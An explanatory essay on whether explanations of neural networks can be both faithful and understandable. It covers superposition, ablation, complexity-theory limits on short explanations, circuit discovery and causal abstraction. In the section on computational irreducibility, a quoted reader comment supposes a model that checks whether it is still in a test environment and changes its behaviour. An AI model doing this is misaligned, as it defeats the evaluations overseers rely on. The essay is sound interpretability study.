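# Faithful and understandable explanations of neural networks: is there a trade-off?

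## What makes an explanation of a neural network faithful, and what makes it understandable?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple operations chained together. Its input is a list of numbers, which might represent the words of a prompt. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes on the results. In a language model, the final outputs are probabilities for the next word. The network's weights, also called parameters, describe the connections between its units and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the outputs of its internal components on a particular input, so they change with every prompt. An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights during training. It starts from random values and, over trillions of attempts at predicting the next word, adjusts them to make the correct word slightly more likely.

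The developers of a language model can read out every weight and record every activation. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of someone's brain plus an electrode on each neuron, and adds that the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation". One difficulty is size. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, quote the language researcher Anders Søgaard as saying that people cannot hold that many parameters in short-term memory while they reconstruct what the network does with them. Another difficulty is that the weights have no labels, so a person with a calculator and enough time could work through all the multiplications and get exactly the network's answer without knowing why it was the answer.

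Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to get from those numbers to a mechanistic explanation, which is an account of which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour, and how. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering. Researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, test it, and go back if it fails. They cannot assume that the network uses a method a human would use. For example, one small network learned to do modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock) using a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

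### A small example: closing a quotation

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount that two groups examined the neurons of older language networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. A small invented network of this kind is enough to introduce the field's main terms.

Suppose a network reads a text one character at a time and has to estimate when a closing quotation mark is due. Its various predictions depend on whether the current position is inside a quotation, whether it is inside brackets, and whether the line is running long. A pattern of internal activity that represents one of these facts is called a feature. If a layer has only two units, it has to store these three features in two numbers. Training can still achieve this by giving each feature its own pair of values. For example,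 (1, 0) could stand for "inside a quotation", (−0.5, 0.87) for "inside brackets" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "long line". Drawn as arrows from one point, the three pairs are 120 degrees apart.

To check for a quotation, the next layer multiplies the current pair by the quotation pair, number by number, adds the two products, and turns any negative sum into zero. Inside a quotation, the check gives 1. Inside brackets or on a long line, the sum is −0.5, which becomes 0. So the layer can tell three features apart using two numbers, as long as only one is present at a time. Researchers call this superposition, meaning that a network stores more features than it has units by letting their patterns overlap. But when a bracket opens inside a quotation, the two patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for quotation and for brackets each return about 0.5 instead of 1. This error matters little if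 the features rarely occur together.

The first unit responds to all three features, at 1 for quotations and −0.5 for the other two. Such a unit is called polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that real neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between words) are also polysemantic, and that some features may spread over several layers. Individual neurons, heads and layers are therefore often the wrong parts to explain. This is why many researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary.

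A feature has an effect only through the parts of the network that produce and use it. One part has to write the quotation pattern when an opening quotation mark appears, another has to maintain it, and a later one has to read it and raise the probability of a closing mark. A set of connected parts that together carry out one behaviour is called a circuit.

To test whether a supposed part of the circuit matters, researchers use ablation: they switch the part off, or fix it at its average value, and see whether the behaviour changes. Setting the first unit to zero inside a quotation changes the pair to (0, 0), so the check returns 0 and the network stops closing its quotations. Setting it to zero inside brackets changes the pair to (0, 0.87) and lowers the bracket check from 1 to about 0.75, so the first unit is not just a quotation unit. A more precise test measures how much of the quotation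 pattern is present and subtracts only that, which disrupts quotations but leaves plain brackets unchanged.

Ablation results are harder to interpret in real networks. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which many separate clusters of components do the same job, and others in which other parts took over the function of a part that was switched off. If the miniature network had a backup quotation detector, ablating the main one would change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the main one had no role.

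### Outputs, steps and omissions

Someone who had never looked inside the network might explain it by the rule that a closing quotation mark is due whenever the number of quotation marks so far is odd. On tidy text, this rule always gives the right answer. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of match behavioural faithfulness, since the explanation and the network produce the same outputs.

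The network does not count, though. Its quotation pattern only switches on and off, whereas a count would rise from 1 to 2 to 3. The stricter standard, which Gauderis and colleagues call explanatory faithfulness, requires the intermediate values implied by the explanation to closely match the network's activations at each layer. From here on, "faithful" refers to this stricter standard. Researchers test whether an explanation meets it by changing the network's internals and comparing results. The counting rule fails such a test because copying the quotation pattern into a sentence with no quotation marks makes the network predict a closing mark, even though the count is zero.

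Agreement on outputs is thus weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Faithfulness in the stricter sense also depends on the inputs. Gauderis and colleagues define it as a matter of degree, relative to a set of inputs, so an explanation can be very faithful on ordinary prose and poor on computer code. Unless the comparison also includes cases where researchers have altered the network's internals, it shows only that the explanation's steps correlate with the network's, not that they cause the same effects.

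An explanation can also be correct in every step it states and still be incomplete. The circuit above (write the pattern, keep it, read it) is a true account of how the miniature network closes quotations, but it omits brackets, even though an open bracket halves the quotation check. A complete explanation would include everything that affects the behaviour it covers, so it would have to include brackets and long lines too, although neither has anything to do with quotations. Two extra features are easy to include, but in a real layer, where thousands of features may share the space, the list of things that slightly disturb any one behaviour could get very long. This is the main reason to expect a conflict between making an explanation complete and keeping it short enough for a person to understand.

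Gauderis and colleagues call an interpretation complete when every component of the model has an explanation. They point out that these explanations could be correct but vague, such as describing a component as "a mathematical function". They therefore ask for enough detail to rebuild each explained component to within a set tolerance. If every rebuilt component is exact, the rebuilt model is exact too. But errors within the tolerance can add up over many layers, so the rebuilt model must still be checked as a whole.

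### Stand-ins for understanding

Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a network, and researchers can measure it on a computer. Understanding also depends on the reader, and readers are unreliable judges of whether they understand. In *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World*, the organisation theorist William Starbuck (2004) describes getting puzzling results from an experiment with a business game in 1966. He spent a couple of weeks working out why each variable correlated with some of the others and not with the rest, and arrived at a logically satisfying theory that accounted for everything. He then traced the calculations back and found that the data were wrong because his assistant had left out two minus signs. Since readers can be mistaken in this way, the field mostly relies on substitute measures that don't depend on readers' own sense of understanding.

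The simplest substitute is to count the parts of an explanation, such as its features or connections. This count is easy to compute, but anyone can lower it by lumping parts together. It also ignores what the parts mean. The miniature layer can be described in terms of its two units, or in terms of quotations, brackets and long lines. The first description scores better because it has two parts instead of three, but the second is the one a person can follow.

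Description length is more principled. It is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language, and Gauderis and colleagues use it to put both sides of the trade-off into one equation:

L(network's behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(network's behaviour | explanation)

The first term on the right is the length of the explanation, their measure of complexity. The last term, their measure of lost faithfulness, is the length of the corrections someone would still need, given the explanation, to recover what the network does. The explanation "It tracks whether the text is inside a quotation" makes the first term very small but leaves the exceptions involving brackets to the corrections. Including those exceptions in the explanation moves bits from the last term to the first.

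Researchers disagree somewhat about how to balance an explanation's faithfulness against its size. According to Schuster and Boge, Søgaard proposes minimising a weighted sum of the explanation's size and its discrepancy from the network. Under that rule, an explanation with an error can score better than an accurate one if it is short enough. Gauderis and colleagues instead set a minimum faithfulness and look for the least complex explanation that meets it, which seems safer when someone will rely on the result. Varying the minimum traces the trade-off frontier, the curve of the highest faithfulness achievable at each size of explanation.

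What description length misses is the reader. A compressed file is shorter than the text it encodes, and nobody can read it. The phrase "inside a quotation" is cheap only for someone who knows what quotations are, and Gauderis and colleagues concede that the complexity of an explanation depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computing ability. Bits also measure the text and not the labour of working out what follows from it: a rule of one line can take a million steps to apply. (Whether a complete explanation can be short at all, even in a favourable language, is partly a matter of mathematical proof.)

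The remaining substitute is prediction. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. This comes closest to what people usually mean by understanding, because it tests whether a reader can do a task. But a person who has learned the counting rule will predict the miniature network perfectly on tidy text while being wrong about the mechanism, so a good test has to include questions about what happens when a part is off. It also has to account for time, because the patient person with the calculator predicts perfectly too. Finally, prediction only covers reasoning from mechanism to behaviour. Starbuck cites several studies which found that people trying to understand computer programs also need to reason backward,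 from what a program does to the assumptions that make it do so. Fixing a faulty network requires the same backward reasoning.

### Bonini's paradox

The worry that a model can become too accurate to be useful is older than interpretability research and is known as Bonini's paradox. Around 1960, Charles Bonini, a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, built a detailed computer simulation of how a hypothetical firm set prices and production levels. The program could quickly run through many years of decisions, and Bonini could vary the firm's procedures or surroundings. But he could not explain why the firm behaved as it did. He wrote in 1963 that the model was so complex that "it is not possible to trace out the behavior pattern throughout the firm".

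Bonini had the whole program, so he did not lack information. A log of the computer's calculations would not have helped him much, because simulations, as Starbuck remarks, take so many tiny steps that the log itself becomes a data-analysis problem. A researcher with a complete record of a network's activations has much the same problem.

The most commonly quoted version of the paradox comes from a 1971 collection on computer simulation by John Dutton and Starbuck, and it presents two different claims as if they were alternatives. The first is that a model of a complex system becomes less understandable as it becomes more complete. The second, which Starbuck repeats in 2004 as his own phrasing, is that a model that gains in realism "becomes just as difficult to understand as the real-world processes it represents". The second claim is about the end point, so it is possible to accept it and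 still doubt that every step toward completeness reduces understanding. For example, adding brackets to the account of the miniature network makes the account longer, but it also explains why the network sometimes fails to close a quotation, which would otherwise look like random error.

Schuster and Boge argue that the most faithful explanation of a neural network is ultimately a complete description of the model, which is too complex for people to understand. This is hard to dispute, but it remains an open question how quickly explanations become harder to understand as they become more faithful. They add that the right level of detail depends on the purpose, since a researcher debugging a model wants more detail than a user deciding whether to trust one prediction.

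The poet Paul Valéry put the dilemma more bluntly in 1942, two decades before Bonini's simulation. In one English version, in *The Collected Works of Paul Valéry, Vol. 14*, he writes that "a simple statement is bound to be untrue" and a statement that is not simple "cannot be utilized". Unlike Valéry's wording, Starbuck's leaves a middle ground, which is where interpretability researchers have to work.

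The trade-off between faithfulness and understanding is separate from the better-known one between a model's accuracy and its interpretability. Schuster and Boge begin with the better-known trade-off, in which deep learning makes impressively accurate predictions but its inner workings are opaque. A bank, for example, might choose between a short decision tree that any loan officer can follow and a deep network that predicts defaults better but that no one can follow. In the trade-off between faithfulness and understanding, the bank already has the network and is choosing how to explain it. If someone found a decision tree as accurate as the network, the bank could use the tree, but the network would still be just as hard to explain. Transparent models can also be too large to understand. Gauderis and colleagues follow earlier work in counting decision trees as completely interpretable because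 their structure is explicit. This applies to a tree with a million branches as much as to one with ten, but a loan officer could read only the smaller tree.

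## Can an explanation be both complete and short?

The simplest argument that a complete explanation cannot be short is based on file size. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make it in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary urging the field to put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp would ideally fit in short-term memory, which they take to mean about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would therefore have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they add, developers might have been able to build a far smaller and more efficient model in the first place.

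They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who made a similar point in 2018 about networks that detect pedestrians. If there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, he said, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

This suspicion is reasonable but unproven. A network can be much larger than a description of the function it computes. For example, the small network that learned modular addition has many weights, but its task can be written in one line. Decades of failure to write rules for recognizing pedestrians show that such rules are hard to find, but they don't show that none exist. Requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph is also very strict, since physicians understand anatomy without holding a textbook in short-term memory. Making the argument precise requires a measure of how much a network computes that doesn't depend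 on how wastefully its developers stored it.

### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity is such a measure. It is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of symbols and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, treat that program as the ultimate compressed version of the string. For example, "01" repeated a million times is two million characters long, but its complexity is tiny because one line of Python prints it.

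Most strings have no such shortcut, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. The choice of programming language makes little difference for long strings, because switching languages adds at most the length of a translator between them, which is fixed.

Rao (2025) points out in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that an explanation which gives a network's output on every input amounts to a program for the network's function. The explanation therefore can't be shorter than the shortest such program, whose length is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. This length is a better lower bound than the terabytes in the informal argument, and it may be far below the size of the network's file.

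Any explanation shorter than the network's own complexity must get some outputs wrong. Rao defines the smallest error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve, which gives a version of the trade-off frontier for output errors. This error never rises as k grows, and it reaches zero at the network's own complexity. The general theorem doesn't establish how quickly the error falls before that point. The rate matters in practice because the unavoidable error might be only one wrong output in a trillion. Rao also shows that, for functions whose output changes at a limited rate as the input changes, the length needed for a given accuracy can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. An explanation that covers only a limited region of inputs can be much shorter.

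### An inequality for any good model

Rao's result applies to a given network, so it doesn't rule out training a different one with a shorter program. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, ask whether any model that performs well in a complex environment could have a complete explanation that people can understand. They prove that four conditions can't all hold: the environment is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is complete, and the explanation is short. They don't define understanding, and assume only that an explanation must be reasonably short for people to understand it.

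Suzuki and Wang give a number or a test for each of the other three conditions. They measure the environment by C(answer | prompt), the complexity of a correct answer given the prompt, which is the length of the shortest program that turns the prompt into the answer. They measure performance by the surprise of the correct answer, defined as −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. An answer with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits, so better models have lower average surprise.

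An explanation counts as complete if a fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any precision. Without this requirement, someone could give every model a serial number and call that an explanation. The definition concerns outputs, but Suzuki and Wang note that the same theorem covers explanations of a network's inner workings if researchers append its internal values to its output.

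Let ℓ be the length of the explanation in bits. For every model, prompt and answer,

surprise + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) + c ≥ C(answer | prompt)

where c is a fixed cost that does not depend on the model, the prompt or the answer. The inequality also holds when one averages both sides over many prompts and answers.

The proof turns the explanation into part of a program. Suppose a model gives three possible answers the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Each answer is assigned a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 that is as long as its probability, so the first runs from 0 to 0.5, the second from 0.5 to 0.75, and the third from 0.75 to 1. In binary, numbers in the first stretch start with 0.0, those in the second with 0.10, and those in the third with 0.11. The digits after the point (0, 10 or 11) are therefore enough to identify the answer. They are 1, 2 and 2 bits long, which equals each answer's surprise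 under the model. This method is called Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, and the version in the proof works for any probabilities, using at most four extra digits.

A person or program with the complete explanation can calculate the probabilities, draw the same line and find which answer the digits point to. The program contains a standard decoding routine and the interpreter, which make up most of c. It also contains the explanation (ℓ bits), some way to mark where the explanation ends (the logarithm), and the digits (the surprise). Given the prompt, it prints the answer, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so, which gives the inequality.

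Suppose the answers have an average complexity of 1,000 bits and the model's average surprise is 400 bits. That leaves 600 bits, of which the logarithmic term contributes about 18, so the explanation needs about 580 bits if we ignore c. At seven bits per ASCII character, that is about 83 characters, or roughly one line of print, which a person could read in a few seconds.

If the gap were a billion bits instead of 600, the explanation would need about 143 million characters. Suzuki and Wang estimate that someone reading at a normal speed all day and all night takes in about 4 billion bits a year, so reading this explanation would take three months. A model's weights are also a complete explanation in Suzuki and Wang's sense. For a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, the weights come to 16 billion bits in a common format, or four years of reading. People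 can memorize much less than they can read. The record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, which corresponds to at most 233,000 bits. The size of the gap between the answers' complexity and the model's surprise therefore determines whether the theorem rules out a readable explanation.

### How large can the gap be?

Nobody can calculate the gap for a real model. Surprise is easy to measure, but no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, and Suzuki and Wang accept that there is little hope of computing their measure of the environment in practice. Compression software doesn't help much either. If a program compresses a set of answers to a million bits, their complexity is at most about a million bits, but the theorem requires a lower bound.

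The constant c can also be large. It includes the length of the interpreter, which represents the reader's background knowledge and enters the proof three times. Even an interpreter for a simple formal language would probably take thousands of bits, enough to cancel the 600-bit gap in the example. If the explanations are in ordinary English, the interpreter has to turn English into exact probabilities, and a program that can do this may well be as large as a language model. Then c could exceed a hundred billion bits, and the inequality would limit explanations only if the gap were larger than that.

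The length of the answer also limits the theorem's bound. A program can always print an answer by containing it, so an answer's complexity can't be much greater than its length. A 500-word reply takes about 20,000 bits, so for a single prompt, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the reply. To get a stronger bound, we have to treat a large batch of questions as one long prompt and ask for a single explanation that covers all of them. It is fair to ask this of an explanation of a whole model, and the bound can grow with the batch.

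It can't grow forever, however. Suppose we put the environment's true probabilities in the model's place and repeat the proof. The result is a program for the answer that consists of a program for the environment plus the digits that point to the answer. On average, the number of digits is close to the entropy, which is the average surprise of a predictor who knows the true probabilities. The *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) state the standard version of this result, for environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate:

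entropy ≤ average complexity ≤ entropy + complexity of the environment + a constant

No model can have an average surprise below the entropy. Subtracting the surprise from the average complexity therefore leaves at most the complexity of the environment, up to small terms, so the theorem never implies that an explanation must be longer than the shortest program for the environment. This makes sense because such a program would be a perfect model and its own complete explanation.

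Suzuki and Wang's Proposition 7 is consistent with this, even though it shows that the average complexity can exceed the entropy by any amount. Their example is an environment with only one possible answer, a string without any pattern that is, say, a million bits long. The entropy is zero because the answer is never in doubt, and a perfect model has zero surprise, so the explanation needs about a million bits. But a program for this environment must also contain the string, so it needs about a million bits too, and the bound reaches the ceiling without exceeding it. Grünwald and Vitányi make a similar point about a source that sends only two messages, whose entropy is at most one bit however complex the messages are.

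By contrast, a sequence of 1,000 fair coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but the best possible model also has a surprise of 1,000 bits. There is no gap between the two, and "every sequence is equally likely" is a complete explanation. Explanations get longer because of fixed content that a model can learn but no short rule generates, not because of randomness in the environment.

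Even a large amount of such content doesn't always require a long explanation. In another of Suzuki and Wang's examples, the environment follows a simple rule, except that a tiny amount of probability has moved from one answer to another, a very long string with no pattern. A full program for this environment has to specify the string, so the program can be arbitrarily long. But a model that ignores the exception performs almost perfectly and has a short, complete explanation.

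The theorem doesn't settle whether good language models can have short complete explanations. That depends on whether a short program can generate human text, or at least predict it nearly as well as the best program does. Suzuki and Wang suspect that none can, because text generation was poor until large models arrived, but they call this a hypothesis that further AI development will have to test. Hinton makes much the same inference about pedestrians. The poor results before large models are good evidence that no one will write a short program for English in the near future, and weaker evidence that no such program exists.

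### What completeness demands

The theorem also covers only explanations that leave out nothing, which is a severe requirement. If a network names the capital of any country, "it looks the country up in a stored list" describes its method, but under Suzuki and Wang's definition a complete explanation has to contain the list, because otherwise nobody could calculate the answers. Language models have learned many names, dates and other facts that no rule generates. An explanation that leaves these out is lossy, but it may still describe how the model retrieves them.

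Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and that regulation should assume that explanations are incomplete. This seems right for models like today's, but the theorem doesn't show how much an explanation must leave out to be short, and Suzuki and Wang leave partial faithfulness to future work. The theorem is compatible with a nearly complete explanation being almost as long as the complete one or a thousandth of its length.

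Gauderis and colleagues discuss a conjecture called the weak principle of explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system of a suitable kind. The rationale is that a model succeeds at a task by exploiting regularities in it, and people's concepts often pick out the same regularities. None of the paper's formal results depends on the conjecture. The Suzuki–Wang theorem doesn't refute it, since "most of the important behaviour" may be a small part of all the system's behaviour.

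### Short explanations that take too long to follow

Kolmogorov complexity, like description length in general, does not measure the work of applying a short rule. Suzuki and Wang list this as a limitation of their theorem. They note that current architectures use the same parameters many times, so their running time is longer than their size suggests.

In *The limited upside of interpretability*, Park (2022) argues that advanced AI systems are plausibly computationally irreducible once they act in a complicated environment. Park takes the definition from the ecologists Beckage and colleagues: a system is computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its future state is to let it run or to simulate every step. The Earth's orbit, by contrast, is reducible, because an astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating each day in between. If advanced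 AI systems are irreducible, the most efficient way to predict what an AI agent will do is to run it in its exact environment, and a detailed study of its circuits would be no quicker. Coarse models could still make reliable predictions, but only about a limited range of things.

Park uses the Human Brain Project as a warning. The project set out to simulate a brain from its neurons upward, at a cost of $1.6 billion, and Park thinks it failed because brains are irreducible. The example doesn't quite support this, because the critics Park quotes objected that the project was premature and had sidelined the scientists who study thought and behaviour. A project can fail for these reasons even if its subject is reducible.

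In a comment below the post, a reader named Erik accepts that nobody can predict an advanced AI's exact actions without running it, but doubts that this matters much. Someone who knows roughly how AlphaZero, a chess-playing program, works can predict that it will win, even though no one can foresee its individual moves without running it. Similarly, researchers might find that a model computes whether it is still in a test environment, and that its behaviour changes completely when they alter the result. They would then be making a coarse prediction from a detailed study of the network. Park replied that the point about exact actions is obviously true and that coarse-grained interpretability is not hopeless, but remained "somewhat pessimistic" about it.

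Work on cellular automata supports Erik's side, at least in principle. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each of which updates its state at every step by a fixed rule based on its own state and its neighbours' states. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into "supercells", looked at them only every few steps, and searched for a simpler rule that the supercells follow. This is an example of coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few summary quantities instead of all its parts. They found such a rule even for an automaton that is irreducible and can run any computer program. A later paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argues that the method works for almost all cellular automata at a large enough scale.

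The analogy with neural networks is limited because the general argument depends on each cell affecting only its neighbours, whereas in a language model a word can affect any later word directly. A coarse rule can also be true but useless if it describes only a quantity that nobody cares about.

Irreducibility hinders prediction more than explanation. Beckage and colleagues, whom Park quotes, write that people can often explain the behaviour of complex ecological systems in hindsight, even if they could not have predicted it. An engineer who wants to know why a model gave a particular wrong answer is also working in hindsight, because the run has already happened and the engineer can repeat it.

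### Finding a small circuit

Even if a network contains a small circuit that accounts for some behaviour, finding it can be extremely hard, as Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They study multi-layer perceptrons, plain layered networks that also occur as components of language models, and treat a circuit as a subset of the neurons. A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the network's output when all the other neurons are removed.

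A network of only 100 neurons has more than a million trillion trillion subsets, so checking them all is impossible. Many problems have algorithms that avoid such a search, but this one probably doesn't. Deciding whether a sufficient circuit of at most a given size exists for a single input is NP-complete. A proposed circuit can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. For circuits that have to work on all possible inputs, the problem is in a class that is probably harder still. Restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't remove the difficulty. There is probably also no fast method that always gets arbitrarily close to the smallest circuit's size.

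Researchers can quickly find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output on a given input and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. They can do this by removing neurons one after another and checking the output each time. If the behaviour fails once every neuron is gone, some removal must have broken it, and the neurons present just before that removal form a quasi-minimal circuit. However, the circuit may also contain any number of neurons that do nothing. According to Adolfi and colleagues, a widely used automatic method works in much the same way, which would explain why it often finds interesting circuits that are larger than necessary and that fail on inputs outside the test set.

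These results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have a regular structure that makes small circuits easy to find, although Adolfi and colleagues judge that the experiments so far suggest otherwise. They also point out that researchers can translate the single-input problem into a standard logic problem, and good software for that problem can often handle hard cases in practice. No comparable translation is available for circuits that have to work on all inputs.

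This last case is the one that matters for Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument, because a small circuit that reproduces a network's output on every input would be the smaller model that they think developers might have built instead. But if such circuits are this hard to find, a developer could train and run a needlessly large network for years without learning that a small one would have been enough.

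## Is a simplified explanation a false one?

If good language models have no short complete explanation, any readable account of one leaves something out, and people disagree about whether that makes it false. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wrote that "Explanations must be wrong." She meant simple models that developers fit to the predictions of an opaque "black box", such as a program that advises judges on bail. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that if the simple model matched the black box on every case, nobody would need the black box. So the simple model must be wrong about the black box in some cases, such as 10% of them if it is right 90% of the time. Rudin thinks people can trust neither such explanations nor the black box behind them, and should use a readable model in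 the first place.

Rudin also objects that a simple model can give nearly the same predictions as the black box while using different features. For example, it might rely on race where the black box relies on something correlated with race. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) responds to Rudin by showing that, on the datasets it covers, predictors built from explanations did almost as well as the black boxes. But it concedes that a predictor built from an unfaithful explanation could score well for the wrong reasons, so this objection stands.

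The argument about the missing 10% is sound for any explanation that gives an exact output for every input. Rao's theorem on short explanations has the same condition. But an explanation can also leave out some inputs, or describe their outputs only roughly, and then the argument doesn't apply.

### Leaving out and getting wrong

The miniature network that tracks quotations, brackets and long lines with two units shows that an explanation can leave out detail without being false. "Inside a quotation, the quotation check returns 1" is false, because an open bracket lowers the check to 0.5. "On short lines, the check is above zero inside a quotation and zero outside" is true even though it doesn't mention brackets, because they change the number but not whether it is above zero. Someone who finds an error in an explanation can therefore often remove it without adding the missing detail, by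 making the claim less precise or limiting where it applies, but the explanation then tells the reader less.

The philosopher Michael Strevens builds a theory of explanation on a similar idea in *Depth* (2008). He starts with a full causal account of an event and removes a detail, or makes it vaguer, whenever the rest still guarantees that the event happens. The details that remain are the ones that made a difference. If a cannonball breaks a window, the explanation leaves out the gravitational pull of Mars and the ball's exact weight, since any heavy ball would have broken the glass. Strevens considers the shorter account the better explanation, not a compromise, because the full one includes things that didn't matter.

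Scientists also assume things they know to be false, which philosophers call idealisation. A standard derivation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, assumes that the molecules never collide. Strevens reads this assumption as a way of marking collisions as irrelevant to the law. Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that scientists may idealise away even causes that matter. The world is too complex for an account that includes every cause to be of much use, so scientists pick out the causal patterns that interest them. The ecologist Richard Levins had defended unrealistic population models on related grounds in 1966. Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that a false model can give understanding if it displays a feature that the real system shares and its inaccuracies are negligible for the purpose.

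One natural idealisation of a neural network is that its features never interfere with each other. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas model breaks down, for instance at high density, but nobody has a comparable list of the conditions under which this idealisation fails in a large language model.

Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the question, such as why a system did one thing rather than another. On this view, an explanation could include everything relevant to its question and still omit most of the mechanism. Craver and Kaplan were replying to critics who had accused philosophers who favour mechanistic explanation of thinking that every added detail improves an explanation. Unlike Potochnik, Craver and Kaplan think that adding a relevant cause makes an explanation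 better, other things being equal.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) describe a case in which adding a relevant detail improved an explanation. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. It is accurate to say that the label influenced the classification, but that doesn't explain why the network relied on the label rather than the apple. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

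This case also shows a weakness of tying relevance to a question. Ordinary reliability testing hadn't revealed the problem, so nobody had reason to ask about labels before the discovery. Partly for this reason, Kästner and Crook want an account of how a whole system is organised, since safety depends on anticipating how it will respond to inputs nobody has tried.

### Coarse but true

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simplified description of a mechanism is true of it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability in *Causal Abstraction*. In their account, a description can be "lossy", meaning that it leaves out detail, and still be exact. Assembly code, for example, describes precisely what a computer does but not how the hardware handles each bit of memory.

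*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard worked example, in which a network receives three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that the network adds x and y, then adds z to the result, as a person might. The partial sum, S = x + y, is the high-level variable. The hypothesis must also specify where the network stores S, say in a group of units L.

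To test this, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the activity at L. The researcher then runs it on (1, 2, 3), overwrites L with the recorded activity, and lets the network finish. If L holds the partial sum, the network should output 12, which is 4 + 5 from the first input plus 3 from the second. The output would instead be 9 (4 + 2 + 3) if L held only x, 15 if it held the full sum, and 6 if it had no influence. This swap, called an interchange intervention, is a more demanding test than ablation because the hypothesis has to predict a particular wrong answer, not just that something changes.

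Causal abstraction requires two routes to the same description to agree. One route is to intervene on the network and then summarise. After the swap, the network's activity translates into a partial sum of 9, a remaining number of 3 and an output of 12. The other route is to summarise and then intervene. The original run on (1, 2, 3) translates into a partial sum of 3, a remaining number of 3 and an output of 6. Changing the partial sum to 9 in this summary and redoing the last addition also gives 12. As an equation,

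τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

where τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions. Here, ω turns "copy the activity at L from the run on (4, 5, 6)" into "set S to 9".

Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs of inputs for the swap at L. If the routes agree on every pair, and a similar test succeeds for the place that stores z, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. For larger problems, researchers test a sample of the swaps and report the share on which the network and the algorithm agree. This share is called interchange intervention accuracy.

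The summary discards information, because 100 combinations of x and y become 19 possible sums. Someone who sees only a sum of 9 can't tell whether it came from 4 + 5 or 3 + 6. The omission is harmless if the rest of the network responds the same way to both, which the swaps check. So the theory offers a testable version of a rule much like Strevens's, which allows an explanation to drop a detail if the detail makes no difference to anything the explanation keeps.

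It also answers part of Rudin's argument. An exact algorithm for adding three digits makes the small network unnecessary, as Rudin would predict. But a language model that can add also does thousands of other things, and an exact account of how it adds would not replace the model for those.

### Partly right about everything, or right about part

Even on this task, a real language model is messier. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. Up to layer 4 it kept the three numbers separate, and at layer 11 it had only the total. Between those layers, the hypothesis that the model adds the first two numbers first was more accurate than hypotheses that start with another pair, but it was still only partly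 accurate.

One hypothesis, that the network adds all three numbers in a single step, did pass perfectly at every layer. It passed because it only restates that the network gets the sums right. A perfect faithfulness score is therefore not useful on its own, since the surest way to get one is to claim nothing about the steps the network takes.

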